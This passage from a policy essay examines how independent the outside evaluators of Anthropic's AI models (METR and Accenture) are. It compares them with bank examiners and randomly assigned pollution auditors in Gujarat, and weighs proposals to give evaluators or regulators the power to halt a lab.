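The examiners also have the backing of a regulator that can order a bank to raise more capital, limit its growth or remove its executives, and the bank cannot replace them with friendlier examiners. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar, told CNBC in September 2026 that evaluators without such power resemble an internal compliance department. SE Gyges thinks "something has gone badly wrong" if Amodei really believes METR could check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank.

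That may be a little unfair, since Amodei presented embedded evaluators mainly as a way to verify whether companies keep their promises. Evaluators can do that without the power to give orders, but somebody else has to act when they find a broken promise, and at present that would have to be customers, legislators or the company's own board.

METR has more freedom to publish its conclusions than an American bank examiner. Examiners' ratings are confidential, so depositors never learn that a regulator has downgraded their bank, although formal orders are usually public. But METR, unlike a bank regulator, cannot order a company to do anything. Publicity can be a threat to a company that sells itself as careful, but it is much less of one to a company whose customers don't mind if it is careless.

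Even evaluators with formal power may not use it in time. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the authority to require the bank to fix them, but they moved too slowly.

Whom the examiner answers to also matters a great deal. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same American banks, which a rule requires them to take turns inspecting. The timetable is fixed in advance, so a difference in ratings cannot simply mean that federal examiners visited worse banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and more banks failed in states where this gap was larger.

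The study suggested that state examiners were lenient largely because of differences in resources and state regulators' concern for the local economy. It found little support for the idea that they hoped for jobs at the banks. An examiner can therefore be lenient without being corrupt, by answering to people who would suffer if the bank lent less.

Labs could borrow the study's design. If METR and Accenture took turns assessing Anthropic's models on a fixed timetable, outsiders could see whether one was consistently more lenient. But it would take a long time to learn much. Agarwal and colleagues had thousands of bank examinations to compare, whereas Anthropic would produce only four to eight Risk Reports in two years, on models that differed greatly.

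### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

The best evidence on how an auditor's independence affects its findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested another system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then made unannounced visits to some of the plants to measure the pollution again. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their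 readings matched these repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only about 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants then cut their emissions by a modest amount overall, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and those that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

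This is much stronger evidence than anything available on AI labs or military lawyers, because the researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. It shows that changing how auditors work can change a company's behaviour as well as its reports. But the researchers introduced the central pool, the random assignment of auditors and the repeat measurements together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

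As in Gujarat's old system, Anthropic chose its evaluator, Accenture, and pays it. The fees may matter less than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Even if all of Anthropic's billion dollars went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In December 2025 the companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude-based services, and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. An evaluator at Accenture who declared Claude unsafe would be criticising a product that thousands of colleagues recommend to clients.

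Anthropic has said that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture would survive losing this work. A reputation for honest evaluation is also valuable to a consulting firm, although the auditors in Gujarat had reputations too.

METR depends less on AI labs for money than for the chance to evaluate their models. It took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But Anthropic supplied free tokens, meaning free use of its models, and METR acknowledges that other AI companies have also given it access and tokens. More importantly, Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. A researcher who needs a lab's permission to study frontier AI may hesitate to offend it, even if someone else pays their salary.

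| Outsider | Who chooses them | Who pays | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Resident bank examiner | The regulator | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | The regulator |
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Chance | A central pool | The regulator |

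Bank supervision suggests that industry money is acceptable if the industry does not control it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gets most of its budget from fees that banks must pay whatever its examiners find. AI labs could finance evaluators in the same way, with a public body collecting the fees and assigning the work.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. There are only a few frontier labs and perhaps a few organisations able to evaluate them, so an evaluator would meet the same labs repeatedly and have reason to stay on good terms with all of them. Repeat measurements would also be harder, because two competent teams can study the same AI model and disagree about what its behaviour means, whereas an engineer in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. The teams could at least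 check each other's factual claims, such as how many employees answered a survey question.

The greatest difference is that a regulator received the audit reports and could close the worst offenders, so honest reports gave the plants a reason to pollute less. If nobody had been able to act on the reports, the auditors might have become just as truthful without making the air any cleaner. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to that hypothetical case.

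### Giving outsiders the power to stop a lab

Several proposals would give evaluators more legal support. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers should have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. This would stop a company from going without evaluators, but would not by itself stop it from replacing a strict one. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

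A requirement to undergo evaluation can also be weaker than it looks. A critique hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a framework that would make developers submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The critique argues that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as the centre has the staff and tools to keep up. In the worst case, a company could benefit from submitting its model as late and as confusingly as the rules allowed.

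AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes furthest, proposing that the government set a maximum level of risk and rely on outside assessors to enforce it. One example is a rule that companies must incur less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. A lab that assessors found to be over the limit would immediately have to change what it was doing.

Taken literally, a limit of 1 per cent a month would allow a risk of about 11 per cent a year, far more than most people would knowingly accept. A lower limit would be just as hard to measure. After eleven weeks with confidential data, METR could only place Anthropic's rate of progress between about 1.3 and 3 times its earlier pace, and progress is much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one assessor put the risk at 0.8 per cent a month and another at 1.2 per cent, neither could easily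 prove the other wrong, but the lab would have to stop only if the second estimate were used. AI Futures Project accepts that its proposal needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out competently.

It might be better for the government to hold the power to stop a lab and for embedded evaluators to supply the evidence, as bank examiners do for their agencies. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment. An engineer may be less frank with someone who could personally halt a project. Some of that caution would remain if the evaluator only reported to a regulator, but the evaluator could raise a doubt early without first deciding whether it justified a halt.

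The government would then need people who could understand the evidence and act within days, since a regulator that took 113 days to respond would often be ruling on a model the lab had already replaced. A temporary halt could help if it began automatically when an evaluator reported a serious breach and lapsed unless the regulator confirmed it within, say, two weeks. False alarms would delay the lab somewhat, but it could no longer get its way by continuing to train the model during a dispute.
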